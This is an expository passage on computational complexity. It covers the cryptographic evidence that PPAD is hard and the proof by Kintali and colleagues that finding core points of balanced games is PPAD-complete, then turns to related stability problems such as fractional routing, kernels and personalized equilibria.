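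This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but the opponent chooses a different graph to defeat each algorithm. Fleming and colleagues proved a related result for a single random source of instances. In their setting, everyone can query the same random function, and an efficient sampler uses it to generate instances of a problem in PPAD. Any solver that makes polynomially many queries succeeds with negligible probability. Their proof adapts a construction that Yamakawa and Zhandry designed to separate quantum from classical query algorithms, so that every instance has a solution and remains hard. Earlier results of this kind also had to assume that some other problem, such as counting the solutions of a formula, was hard.

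Query bounds do not settle how hard the problem is for a real algorithm, which receives the circuits themselves and may study them, as in the example of adding 1. Fleming and colleagues point out that hardness in the query setting does not always carry over to explicit circuits. It is still open whether standard cryptographic assumptions could replace their random function.

Conversely, a problem that needs few queries may still take a long time to solve. Fleming and colleagues studied a variant of End of the Line in which a counter rises along each edge and any evidence of a second line also counts as a solution. With a random function, polynomially many queries are enough to solve this variant with probability at least 2/3. But their solver has no limit on computation between queries, so the variant could still take too long to solve in practice.

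### Hard lines from cryptography

To get evidence that End of the Line is hard when the circuits are given explicitly, researchers have built instances whose solutions would break a cryptographic system. They usually start with a long computation in which each step is easy but the final result seems infeasible to compute. One example is iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number modulo N, the product of two large secret primes.

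If N = 77 and the first number is 2, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the intermediate steps, because exponents matter only modulo 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴. Since 1024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the result is 2⁴ = 16. For a large N with unknown factors, nobody knows such a shortcut.

If the line's nodes were only the numbers in this sequence, a solver could write down an arbitrary number and output it as the start of a new line, which would count as a solution. Each node therefore also carries a short proof that its number is the result of t squarings, and the circuits treat nodes with invalid proofs as isolated. It must also be infeasible to find two valid proofs for the same number, since the extra proof could again create a new line. Undoing a squaring is hard without the factors of N, so each node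 also stores a few earlier results, arranged so that the predecessor circuit can step back by recomputing them.

Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues explain in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* how such proofs can stay short. To support the claim that T squarings turn g into h, the prover supplies the value μ reached halfway. This splits the claim into two of half the length, from g to μ and from μ to h. A random number r combines them into one claim, that T/2 squarings turn gʳμ into μʳh. About 30 rounds reduce a billion squarings to one or two, which anyone can check directly. Normally a verifier would choose r, but a circuit has no verifier to interact with, so it computes r from the earlier messages with a hash function. This replacement is called the Fiat–Shamir method, and the known results differ largely in what they assume to justify it.

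Bitansky and colleagues showed that PPAD problems are hard if *learning with errors* (LWE) and iterated squaring are both hard. In LWE, one must recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, each with a small error. They proved that any polynomial-time algorithm that solves PPAD problems with non-negligible probability would yield a polynomial-time attack on LWE or on iterated squaring. The proof also gives a way to generate hard instances.

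Other results start from different assumptions. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) does not use iterated squaring. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of the field a 2026 result by Choudhuri based on the *short integer solution* problem (SIS). SIS is the problem of finding a short nonzero integer vector x with Ax = 0 modulo q, for a random matrix A. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), solving SIS on average is at least as hard as approximately solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) in the worst case.

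| Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Functional encryption, a tool for revealing only chosen functions of encrypted data, is secure | The known constructions need three separate hardness assumptions at once |
| LWE resists even subexponential-time attacks | PPAD could be easy while LWE still resists all polynomial-time attacks |
| LWE and iterated squaring resist polynomial-time attacks | A large quantum computer could factor N and break iterated squaring |
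| LWE resists polynomial-time attacks, and some polynomial-time computations with limited memory have no much faster method | The second assumption is widely believed but unproved |
| SIS is hard, and so is a certain search for a planted solution | The search must be exponentially hard, a much stronger demand than ruling out polynomial-time algorithms |

Many of these results concern the variant of End of the Line with a rising counter. Because this variant is a special case of End of the Line, its hardness carries over to PPAD. An algorithm for breaking LWE would remove some of the evidence that PPAD is hard, but it would not find core points or Nash equilibria. The hard instances are also highly artificial, and games translated from them need not resemble those that arise in practice.

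### The question in December 2026

Several events in 2026 tested the assumptions behind this evidence. In August, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) described a proposed quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to LWE. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon proved that no repair to its analysis can make the algorithm work, so this attempt did not break LWE. Bernstein (2026) reported that their proof is computer-checked and shows that the algorithm's amount of computation divided by its probability of success is at least 2^(n/9).

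The exponential-time hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose algorithm also counts the solutions. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

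This undercut one of the earlier arguments for the hardness of PPAD. Bitansky and colleagues list a result that assumed both the exponential-time hypothesis and the hardness of a problem about bilinear groups, algebraic structures used in cryptography. The theorem is still valid, but one of its premises is false, so it is no longer evidence that PPAD is hard. The assumptions in the table above do not include the hypothesis.

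The new algorithms do not put PPAD in FP. Batziou and colleagues consider how these algorithms affect the variant with a counter. Translating an instance into 3-SAT gives a running time that is subexponential in N, the length of the whole instance. But N may be far larger than n, the number of bits in the counter, and walking the line takes only about 2ⁿ steps. If n is 100 and N is 10,000, a method that is subexponential in N may still be slower than the walk. As a precaution, Batziou and colleagues still based their results on a weaker conjecture about this variant than the direct analogue of the refuted hypothesis.

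The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries all possibilities unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

As of December 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists. The refuted hypothesis had also been a standard assumption, so the wide belief that LWE or SIS is hard is weaker evidence than it seemed a year earlier. Still, a polynomial-time method for finding core points in the listed form would now have to break LWE or iterated squaring, and decades of work on Nash equilibria and fixed points have not produced one.

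## How is finding a core point proved PPAD-complete?

The proof turns every balanced game in listed form into an instance of End of the Line, which shows that finding a core point belongs to PPAD. It also turns every problem in PPAD into a balanced game.

In 2008 Kintali proved that finding the set J in Scarf's lemma is PPAD-complete. The problem could still have been easier for the special matrices that come from games, so Kintali listed the complexity of finding core points as an open problem. A year later Kintali and colleagues solved it by constructing hard games directly, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2013.

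### Giving Scarf's path a direction

Scarf's translation turns a listed game into matrices, so the first half of the proof only has to reduce the matrix problem to End of the Line. Scarf's search follows a path through a graph in which every vertex has at most two neighbours, but the edges have no direction. Finding a second endpoint in such a graph defines the class PPA, which contains PPAD. Nobody knows whether the two classes are equal, so Scarf's argument by itself only places the problem in PPA.

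End of the Line requires circuits that find the next and previous node for *any* node, including one in the middle of a path, without retracing the steps that lead there. The circuits therefore have to work out the direction of each link from the node alone. Someone who walks the path from its beginning can point every link away from the start because they remember where they came from, but the circuits don't have that information.

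Kintali and colleagues take a rule for this from Todd (1976), *Orientation in Complementary Pivot Algorithms*, which extends a rule that Shapley had found for the Lemke–Howson algorithm. The nodes are now pairs (F, S). F is a feasible basis that contains column 1, and S is a subordinating set that contains every column of F except column 1. Such a pair is *unmatched*. In a *matched* pair the two sets are equal, so the pair is a solution. Todd's rule gives each unmatched pair a sign, which one can compute as follows:

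1. Write down the columns of F with column 1 first and the others in any order. Note whether the determinant of these columns of B is positive or negative.
2. Write down S in the same order, with the column that F lacks in the place of column 1. Each column of S is the worst column of exactly one player, so this gives an order of the players. Note whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to sort them.
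3. The pair is positive if the determinant is positive and the number of swaps even, or if the determinant is negative and the number odd. Otherwise it is negative.

The order chosen for the shared columns does not matter, since swapping two of them reverses both results.

Every pivot between unmatched pairs reverses the sign. In a feasible pivot, the entering column replaces the leaving one in F. The determinant keeps its sign because the leaving column's weight falls as the entering column's weight rises, but the two columns also trade places in the written order of S, which changes the number of swaps by an odd amount. In an ordinal pivot, F stays the same and two players exchange worst columns, which also changes the number of swaps by an odd amount.

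We can now direct every feasible pivot from a positive pair to a negative one, and every ordinal pivot from a negative pair to a positive one. An unmatched pair in the middle of a path has one neighbour of each kind, so it has exactly one way in and one way out. For the three players who want to pair up, the path looks like this:

| F | S | Determinant | Order of players | Sign | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
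| {1,2,3} | {2,3,5} | 1 | 1, 2, 3 (even) | positive | feasible pivot |
| {1,3,5} | {2,3,5} | −1 | 2, 3, 1 (even) | negative | ordinal pivot |
| {1,3,5} | {3,5,6} | −1 | 1, 3, 2 (odd) | positive | feasible pivot |
| {1,5,6} | {3,5,6} | 1 | 3, 2, 1 (odd) | negative | ordinal pivot |
| {1,5,6} | {4,5,6} | 1 | 2, 3, 1 (even) | positive | feasible pivot, to the solution |

The first pair has no ordinal neighbour, so it is the known source. Every other node with a single link, on this line or any other, is a matched pair. The two circuits are small because pairs can be checked and pivots computed quickly. This reduces Scarf's lemma to End of the Line, so finding a core point of a listed game is in PPAD.

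*Oriented Euler complexes and signed perfect matchings* gives a short general proof that the two ends of a pivoting path have opposite signs. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. Every end except the known source is a solution, so without ties, the number of sets J that satisfy Scarf's lemma is odd.

### A cube with four colours

The second half of the proof starts from a problem about a cube. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) reduced this problem to finding Nash equilibria. Kintali and colleagues borrow much of their method.

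Divide a cube with side 1 into 2³ⁿ cubelets with side 2⁻ⁿ. A circuit receives the position of a cubelet as three n-bit numbers and returns one of four colours. Each colour stands for a shift by a tiny amount α:

- colour 1 is a shift of (α, 0, 0);
- colour 2 is a shift of (0, α, 0);
- colour 3 is a shift of (0, 0, α);
- colour 0 is a shift of (−α, −α, −α).

The circuit must colour the cubelets at the surface so that no shift leads out of the cube. Cubelets on the three lower faces must have colours that shift points up and away from one of those faces, and cubelets on the three upper faces must have colour 0. The task, called three-dimensional Brouwer, is to find a point where eight cubelets meet and all four colours appear among them.

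A point where all four colours meet always exists, and it is a discrete version of a Brouwer fixed point. The four colours' shifts add up to zero, so they can cancel near such a point. If any colour is missing, no mixture of the remaining shifts cancels. With n = 100 there are 2³⁰⁰ cubelets, too many to list, but the circuit that computes their colours may be short. Finding a point where all four colours meet, given the circuit, is the three-dimensional Brouwer problem, which is PPAD-complete.

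Reducing it to a game requires making the players carry out the circuit's computation. Daskalakis and colleagues did this in 2005 with games in which players randomise over their actions. Kintali and colleagues use a much simpler kind of game, which they invented for the purpose.

### Preference games

Imagine a group of bloggers who each fill a blog with a mixture of original writing and material copied from the others. Each blogger ranks everybody's writing, including their own, by preference. Nobody can copy more from a blog than its owner wrote.

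In a preference game, each player i spreads a total weight of 1 over all the players. The weight that i puts on another player j must not exceed the weight that j puts on itself. An equilibrium is a choice of weights in which no player can move weight from a less preferred player to a more preferred one. Each player therefore puts as much weight as possible on its first choice, then on its second, and so on, until the total reaches 1. Others' choices don't limit the weight a player puts on itself, so the player never has to put weight on anyone it likes less than itself, and we can leave those players off its preference list.

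Suppose player 1 likes player 2 best, player 2 likes player 3 best, player 3 likes player 1 best, and each likes itself second. If player 1 puts weight w on itself, player 3 puts w on player 1 and 1 − w on itself. Player 2 then puts w on itself, so player 1 must put 1 − w on itself. Since player 1's weight on itself is also w, w must be 1/2. The game therefore has a fractional solution but no all-or-nothing one, as with the three players who want to pair up.

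Every preference game has an equilibrium, by standard fixed-point theorems, but it may have many, and a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In an example from Kintali and colleagues, player x likes a best, then b, then c, then itself. The other players' preferences allow an equilibrium in which a, b and c put 1/2, 1 and 0 on themselves, so x puts 1/2 on a and 1/2 on b. In another equilibrium, they put 1/2, 0 and 1 on themselves, so x puts 1/2 on a and 1/2 on c. Halfway between the two, a, b and c each put 1/2 on themselves, and x puts 1/2 on a and 1/4 on each of b and c. This is not an equilibrium, because x would rather move its weight from c to b. The set of equilibria is therefore not convex, so convex programming, including linear programming, cannot find an equilibrium directly.

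### Arithmetic with preferences

A player's *value* is the weight that the player puts on itself. A gadget is a small group of players whose preferences force one of them to have a value computed from the values of others. In the following table, X has value a, Y has value b, and each list ranks players from most to least preferred.

| Gadget | Preference lists | Value of the output |
|---|---|---|
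| NOT(X) | N: X, N | 1 − a |
| SUM(X, Y) | S₁: X, Y, S₁; S: S₁, S | min(1, a + b) |
| DIFF(X, Y) | D₁: X, D₁; D: D₁, Y, D | max(0, a − b) |
| HALF(X) | H₁: X, H₁; H: H₁, H₂, H; H₂: H₁, H₃, H₂; H₃: H₁, H, H₃ | a/2 |

In NOT, player N puts as much weight as it can on X, which is a, and keeps the rest. In SUM, player S₁ puts a on X and b on Y, as far as its total of 1 allows, and keeps max(0, 1 − a − b). Player S then acts as a NOT of S₁ and keeps min(1, a + b). In DIFF, player D puts 1 − a on D₁. This leaves a, of which it puts as much as possible on Y, and it keeps whatever remains. (The 2009 text swaps min and max in its formulas for SUM and DIFF, although the preference lists are right.)

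If a and b are each 0 or 1, SUM works as a logical OR. AND can be built from NOT and OR, because "X and Y" is false exactly when "not X or not Y" is true. Two NOT gadgets in a row copy a value. SUM doubles a value by adding it to a copy of itself, and the copy is needed because a list cannot contain the same player twice.

HALF needs a cycle of preferences. Suppose X has value 0.6. Player H₁ puts 0.6 on X and keeps 0.4. The other three players all like H₁ best, so each puts 0.4 on H₁ and has 0.6 left. H divides its 0.6 between H₂ and itself, H₂ between H₃ and itself, and H₃ between H and itself. These choices are consistent only if each player puts 0.3 on the next and keeps 0.3. If H kept 0.5, for instance, H₃ would put 0.5 on H and keep 0.1. H₂ would then put 0.1 on H₃ and keep 0.5, so H could keep only 0.1.

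The last gadget, LESS, compares two values a and b by subtracting b from a with DIFF and then doubling the result several times. If a is at most b, the difference is 0 and stays 0. If a exceeds b by at least some small ε, about log₂(1/ε) doublings raise the difference to 1. For example, three doublings are enough when ε = 1/8.

But if a exceeds b by only 0.05, three doublings give 0.4, which is neither a yes nor a no. More doublings shrink this zone of uncertainty, but no gadget can remove it. With a perfect comparison, one could build a player whose value has to be 1 if it is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is more than 1/2. A game with that player would have no equilibrium, but every preference game has one.

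### Running the circuit

The game has three *coordinate players*, whose values x, y and z are the coordinates of a point in the cube. The other players read this point, run the colour circuit on it and send the result back to the coordinate players.

The circuit takes bits as input, so LESS gadgets first extract the binary digits of each coordinate. Take x = 0.8 and n = 3. The first gadget compares 0.8 with 1/2 and gives 1. HALF and DIFF gadgets then subtract 1/2, which leaves 0.3. This exceeds 1/4, so the second bit is also 1, and subtracting 1/4 leaves 0.05. This is below 1/8, so the third bit is 0. The bits 110 represent 6, which means x lies between 6/8 and 7/8.

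Each gate of the circuit now has its own player, with NOT, OR and AND gadgets as needed, so the number of players grows only with the size of the circuit, even though the cube has exponentially many cubelets.

If a point is very close to the boundary between two cubelets, the comparison may not produce a bit, and the circuit may then return a meaningless output. The reduction has to handle this case because solutions lie exactly at such boundaries. Following Daskalakis and colleagues, it runs copies of the circuit on a large constant number of points around (x, y, z) and averages the shifts. Only a few of these points can be too close to a boundary, so their errors have little effect on the average.

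Finally, SUM and DIFF gadgets add the average shift to a copy of each coordinate, and their output is the player that represents that coordinate. In an equilibrium, each of x, y and z must therefore equal itself plus its average shift, so all three average shifts must be zero, apart from the effect of the few misread points. Colour 0 lowers all three coordinates and each other colour raises only one, so the four colours must be about equally common among the sampled points. All four therefore occur near (x, y, z), and the point where their cubelets meet solves the original problem.

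The 2009 text sketches a shorter loop that adds 1 to a coordinate unless both upward and downward shifts occur around the point. Taken literally, this loop allows a false equilibrium at (1, 1, 1), because SUM cannot raise the coordinates above 1. Adding the signed average instead avoids this, because colour 0 at the upper faces pushes the point back down.

### From preferences to a stable fractional matching

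The next step turns a preference game into a matching problem on a hypergraph, a network whose links (hyperedges) can each join any number of vertices. Each vertex ranks the hyperedges that contain it. A fractional matching gives every hyperedge a nonnegative weight so that the weights at each vertex add up to at most 1. It is *stable* if every hyperedge e has a vertex v for which the hyperedges that v ranks at least as high as e have a total weight of exactly 1. The weight of e then can't increase without reducing the weight of another hyperedge that v ranks at least as high.

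In the example of three players who want to pair up, the hyperedges are the three pairs, and a weight of 1/2 on each pair is stable. Player 2 is full and likes {2,3} at least as much as {1,2}, so it has no reason to want more of {1,2}. The same argument applies to the other two pairs. Aharoni and Fleiner used Scarf's lemma to prove that every such system has a stable fractional matching.

For each player i in the preference game, Kintali and colleagues create two vertices, i and a marker i\*. The hyperedges are:

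- {i\*} for each player i;
- {i, i\*} ∪ J for each player i and each set J of players who prefer i to themselves, including the empty set.

The marker shows that a hyperedge of the second kind belongs to i, even if other players in it also have hyperedges that contain i. The weight of this hyperedge is a part of i's own weight that all the players in J copy. To translate a matching back, let the weight that i puts on itself be the total weight of i's hyperedges, and let the weight that k puts on i be the total weight of those that also contain k. Player k then puts no more on i than i puts on itself.

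A vertex k compares hyperedges of different players by k's preferences over those players. Between two hyperedges of the same player, it prefers one that contains the other. The marker i\* also prefers larger hyperedges, and it likes {i\*} least. (The 2009 text leaves the marker's ranking of the larger hyperedges open, but the proof needs this order.)

These rankings force the weights to be an equilibrium. First, k has a total weight of 1. The hyperedge {k, k\*} must have a full vertex. If that vertex is k\*, then k is full too, because every hyperedge that k\* ranks at least as high as {k, k\*} contains k.

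Now suppose that k could improve. Then k puts some weight on a player ℓ while it prefers another player i, on whom it could put more. So some hyperedge g of i has positive weight and does not contain k. Every member of g prefers g ∪ {k} to g and already puts some weight on g, so none of them can be full with hyperedges that they like at least as much as g ∪ {k}. By stability, k must be full with hyperedges that it likes at least as much as g ∪ {k}. But k puts some of its weight on a hyperedge of ℓ, which it likes less. This is a contradiction, so k cannot improve.

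The number of hyperedges can grow exponentially with the number of admirers, because a player with d admirers needs a hyperedge for each of the 2ᵈ sets J. If nobody has more than d admirers, n players give at most n(2ᵈ + 1) hyperedges. A player with 50 admirers would alone need more than 10¹⁵. The reduction therefore has to limit how many admirers each player has before it creates the hypergraph.

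Chains of COPY gadgets limit how many admirers each player has. If many players need the value of X, one uses X itself, the next uses a copy, the next a copy of that copy, and so on. Kintali and colleagues show that each player then has at most two admirers, and at most three connections in all, counting both its admirers and the players it prefers to itself. With at most two admirers per player, the bound is 5n hyperedges.

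The circle of three players from above gives nine hyperedges. Player 3 is the only admirer of player 1, so player 1 has the hyperedges {1\*}, {1,1\*} and {1,1\*,3}, and players 2 and 3 each have three of the same form. The stable matching gives weight 1/2 to each of {1,1\*,3}, {2,2\*,1}, {3,3\*,2}, {1\*}, {2\*} and {3\*}, and weight 0 to {1,1\*}, {2,2\*} and {3,3\*}.

### From the matching to a core point

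The last step turns the vertices into the players of an NTU game and the hyperedges into its coalitions. For each vertex v, Kintali and colleagues add a partner v′ and a hyperedge {v, v′}, which v ranks last. Each coalition then gets a single utility vector, in which each member's utility is the coalition's rank on that member's list, counting up from 0 at the bottom. Since v ranks {v, v′} at 0, every original hyperedge gives each of its vertices a utility of at least 1.

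In the circle, the vertex of player 1 belongs to four coalitions:

| Coalition | Utility for player 1 |
|---|---|
| {2, 2\*, 1} | 3 |
| {1, 1\*, 3} | 2 |
| {1, 1\*} | 1 |
| {1, 1′} | 0 |

These numbers only record an order. Like every game in listed form, this one is balanced and has a core point u.

The linear program that tests whether u belongs to V(N) also recovers the matching. It has a variable x_S ≥ 0 for each listed coalition S that can give all its members at least their part of u, and for each player who has utility 0 in u and could stay alone. The condition is that, for every player i,

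Σ x_S = 1, summed over the coalitions S that contain i.

The 2009 text omits single-player coalitions, but the program needs them because a partner v′ would otherwise have to put all its weight on {v, v′}. A solution exists because u belongs to V(N).

The weights on the original hyperedges form a stable fractional matching. Let T be any original hyperedge. Since T does not block u, some member i gets at least as much in u as T would give it, which is at least 1. Every coalition with positive weight that contains i gives i at least uᵢ, so i likes it at least as much as T. None of these coalitions is {i, i′} or {i}, since those are worth 0. The original hyperedges that contain i and that i likes at least as much as T therefore have total weight 1, as stability requires.

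One core point of the game for the circle gives 2 to each of players 1, 2 and 3, 1 to each marker and 0 to each partner. Only two coalitions can give player 1 a utility of 2 or more, and the same is true of players 2 and 3. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the weights on {1,1\*,3}, {2,2\*,1} and {3,3\*,2}, the linear program requires

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₃ + x₁ = 1.

All three weights are therefore 1/2. In the preference game, this means each player in the circle puts 1/2 on itself and 1/2 on its favourite, which is the equilibrium.

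For a hard instance, the same steps turn the core point into a matching, the matching into an equilibrium, and the equilibrium into a point in the cube where four colours meet. Three-dimensional Brouwer is PPAD-complete, so finding core points and finding stable fractional matchings are both PPAD-hard. Both problems also reduce to Scarf's lemma and from there to End of the Line, so they are PPAD-complete.

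### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns games given as a list of coalitions and their best outcomes, and Kintali and colleagues say that their reduction to Scarf's lemma assumes this form. If a game is described more compactly, Scarf's matrices could be exponentially larger than the input, so this argument does not show that the problem is in PPAD.

V(N) must also be the set that the balanced collections generate. If all the players together could give everyone more than any smaller coalition offers, that outcome would be a core point, so finding one would be trivial.

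Within the listed form, the hard games are fairly simple. With at most two admirers per player, no coalition has more than four members. Each coalition has one utility vector, and with at most three connections per player, all the utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 6. The difficulty comes from how many small coalitions overlap. It also depends on letting the number of players grow, because for any fixed number of players, trying every combination of listed utilities takes polynomial time.

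This hardness result is about the worst case, so an algorithm might still be fast on most games that arise in practice. The hard games encode an entire circuit in the players' preferences, and there is no particular reason for a dispute over budgets or housing to have that structure.

The theorem is about finding any one core point. Finding a particular core point, such as the one with the highest total utility, is at least as hard and possibly much harder. Allowing a small error makes the problem easier in principle, but Kintali and colleagues extend their reductions to some approximate versions.

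## Which related stability problems are equally hard?

The hardness proof for core points starts from preference games, which Kintali and colleagues also used to show that several other stability problems are PPAD-complete, including one from internet routing and one from graph theory. Later researchers studied how far a matching problem can be simplified and still be hard, and whether knowing in advance that a solution without fractions exists makes it easier.

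### Small hyperedges and short preference lists

Finding a stable fractional matching in a hypergraph is PPAD-complete even when every vertex has degree at most three, meaning that it belongs to at most three hyperedges and ranks only those in its preference list. Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2018) proved this in *On the Complexity of Stable Fractional Hypergraph Matching*. According to them, the original proof of PPAD-completeness already covered the case where no degree exceeds five.

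The method replaces a vertex that has a long preference list with a chain of copies, each of which takes over one hyperedge. Suppose a vertex v ranks the hyperedges e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ in that order. Its copies are v₁ to v₄, and between each copy and the next is a connector, a new vertex linked to both by hyperedges of size two. Each copy ranks its link to the previous connector first, then its own hyperedge, then its link to the next connector. Each connector prefers the copy before it to the copy after it.

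In any stable solution, the link into a copy then carries the total weight of the hyperedges that v prefers to the copy's own hyperedge. If e₁ has weight 0.2 and e₂ has weight 0.5, the link into v₂ carries 0.2 and the link into v₃ carries 0.7. This leaves v₃ at most 0.3 for e₃, the same as v would have had. No copy belongs to more than three hyperedges.

In *On the complexity of stable hypergraph matching* (2022), Gergely Csáji proved that the problem is still PPAD-complete when all degrees and hyperedge sizes are at most three. The proof uses two other problems whose fractional versions are PPAD-complete. In one, couples apply together for hospital jobs, and in the other, every hyperedge joins one member from each of three groups.

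Lowering either limit to two makes the problem easy. If every hyperedge has two vertices, it becomes the roommate problem with time-sharing, for which a polynomial-time algorithm by Tan exists. For degree two, Ishizuka and Kamiyama give a short algorithm:

1. Look for a hyperedge that all its vertices like best among the hyperedges that remain.
2. Give it weight 1, give weight 0 to every hyperedge that shares a vertex with it, and remove them all.
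3. Repeat until no such hyperedge remains, then give every remaining hyperedge weight 1/2.

The last step works because each remaining hyperedge has a vertex that prefers another remaining hyperedge. That vertex belongs only to these two hyperedges, so their weights of 1/2 add up to its limit of 1. The three players who want to pair up are an example, since each has at most two possible partners. With degree three, three hyperedges of weight 1/2 could share a vertex and exceed its limit.

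Király and Pap (2012), in *Stable multicommodity flows*, studied networks of agents who buy and sell several goods. Agents rank their trading partners separately for each good, and each seller-buyer pair also has a joint ranking of the goods they could trade. A stable flow of goods always exists, but Csáji (2022) showed that finding one is PPAD-complete even with three goods and at most three connections per agent.

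### Routes that never settle

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each network reaches a destination by picking a route that one of its neighbours uses and adding itself to the front. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong modelled this as the stable paths problem, in which every node ranks some of its possible paths to a destination d, and found instances with no stable solution. Kintali and colleagues note that this would explain why internet routes sometimes oscillate. Oscillation creates extra work for the network, puts packets out of order and makes faults hard to trace.

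Three nodes are enough to cause it. Each node prefers to reach d through a neighbour rather than directly: node 1 through node 2, node 2 through node 3, and node 3 through node 1. A node can do this only while that neighbour uses its own direct route.

Suppose node 1 uses its direct route. Then node 3 goes through node 1, so node 2 cannot go through node 3 and must use its direct route. But then node 1 prefers to go through node 2. Suppose instead that node 1 goes through node 2. Then node 2 is using its direct route, which it does only if node 3 is not using its own. So node 3 must be going through node 1, which is impossible because node 1 is not using its direct route. So no choice of one route per node is stable.

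In 2008 Haxell and Wilfong allowed nodes to divide their traffic between routes. In this fractional stable paths problem, each node v puts a weight w_v(P) on every path P in its list, subject to two conditions:

- *Unity condition:* the weights that v puts on its paths add up to at most 1.
- *Tree condition:* if S is a path that starts at another node u, the total weight that v puts on paths ending in S is at most w_u(S).

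The tree condition means that no node can send more along a neighbour's route than the neighbour does. A solution is stable if every path Q in the list of every node v meets at least one of two conditions. Either v has placed its full weight of 1 on paths it ranks at least as high as Q, or Q ends in some shorter path S that v has filled to the limit w_u(S), using only paths it ranks at least as high as Q.

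In the example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the weights that the nodes put on their direct routes. Node 1 puts as much as it can on the route through node 2, which is x₂, and the rest on its direct route. The other nodes do the same, so

x₁ = 1 − x₂, x₂ = 1 − x₃, x₃ = 1 − x₁.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives x₁ = 1 − x₁. The only stable solution therefore puts 1/2 on each of the six routes.

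These are also the equations for the three bloggers who each prefer to copy the next. Kintali and colleagues turn any preference game into a routing problem by making the weight a player puts on itself the weight of its direct route, and the weight it puts on player j the weight of its route through j. This reduction proves that finding a fractional solution to the routing problem is PPAD-hard.

Haxell and Wilfong proved that a fractional solution always exists. In Kintali and colleagues' outline, the proof first uses Scarf's lemma to find a solution that may exceed the limits of the tree condition by a small amount ε. It then lets ε shrink to zero and takes a limit, as Scarf's proof does for games with infinitely many options. The paths can pass the stability tests in only finitely many ways, so one of these ways recurs along the sequence and still holds in the limit. The limit is therefore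 an exact stable solution.

No single run of Scarf's procedure reaches this limit, so Kintali and colleagues used another method to place the problem in PPAD. If ε is small enough, an approximate solution shows which weights can be zero in an exact solution, and linear programming then finds the remaining weights. Some exact solution therefore consists of fractions short enough to write down.

The problem remains PPAD-hard under more realistic preferences, where every node prefers shorter paths but may assign its own lengths to the links. It is still hard if these lengths obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than a direct link, provided that some links are missing from the network. If every link were available, the problem would be trivial, because every node could take its direct route.

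### Kernels and personalized equilibria

A *kernel* of a directed graph is a set of vertices with no arcs between them, such that every vertex outside the set has an arc into it. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur (2026) explain in *Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs* that stable matchings are a special case. Each vertex of the directed graph represents a hyperedge, and there is an arc from e to f if some vertex of the hypergraph belongs to both and prefers f. A kernel is then a set of hyperedges that do not overlap, such that every other hyperedge shares a vertex with a hyperedge in the set, and that vertex prefers the one in the set.

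Some graphs have no kernel. Take five vertices in a ring, each with an arc to the next. A kernel would have to contain exactly one end of every arc, so its members would alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of vertices. Weights of 1/2 do work, and they form a *strong fractional kernel*. This is a set of weights that meets two conditions:

- Every clique, meaning a set of vertices of which every two are joined by an arc, has a total weight of at most 1.
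- Every vertex v belongs to a clique of total weight 1 in which all the other members receive an arc from v.

Aharoni and Holzman used Scarf's lemma to prove that a strong fractional kernel exists in every *clique-acyclic* graph, meaning one in which no clique contains a cycle of one-way arcs. Some such condition is necessary because a directed triangle has no strong fractional kernel. Each vertex and its successor would need a total weight of at least 1, so the three weights would sum to at least 1.5, but the triangle is itself a clique and may have a total weight of at most 1. Kintali and colleagues proved that finding a strong fractional kernel in a clique-acyclic graph is PPAD-complete if there is a fixed limit on the size of its cliques.

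They also introduced *personalized equilibria*, a looser kind of equilibrium for ordinary games. Each player chooses how often to use each strategy, then decides separately how to pair those strategies with the other players' strategies, whereas in a Nash equilibrium independent chance determines the pairing. For example, one manager at a clothing company might choose what share of the trousers are striped, while another chooses what share of the shirts are woollen. Each manager then receives half of everything and combines it into the outfits that sell best in their own shop.

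In a simple game, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, both show heads half the time and each wins half the time. These choices also form a personalized equilibrium, in which both players always win because Ann pairs heads with heads while Bob pairs heads with tails.

With two players, a personalized equilibrium is easy to find. The algorithm starts with any strategy, takes the other player's best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on until a strategy repeats. Each player then spreads their weight equally over their own strategies in the loop. With four or more players, the problem is PPAD-complete. The proof starts from a game with many players, each of whom interacts with at most three others, and divides the players into three teams so that no two members of a team interact. In the new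 game, one player acts for each team, and a fourth player's payoffs force the other three to give equal weight to every team member. Kintali and colleagues left the case of three players open.

### Does a guaranteed whole-number solution help?

Every solution in the routing example and in the ring of five vertices needs fractions, which may be why these problems are hard. If so, the search should be easier in hypergraphs that always have a stable matching with only the weights 0 and 1. In such cases the players can split into coalitions without dividing their time.

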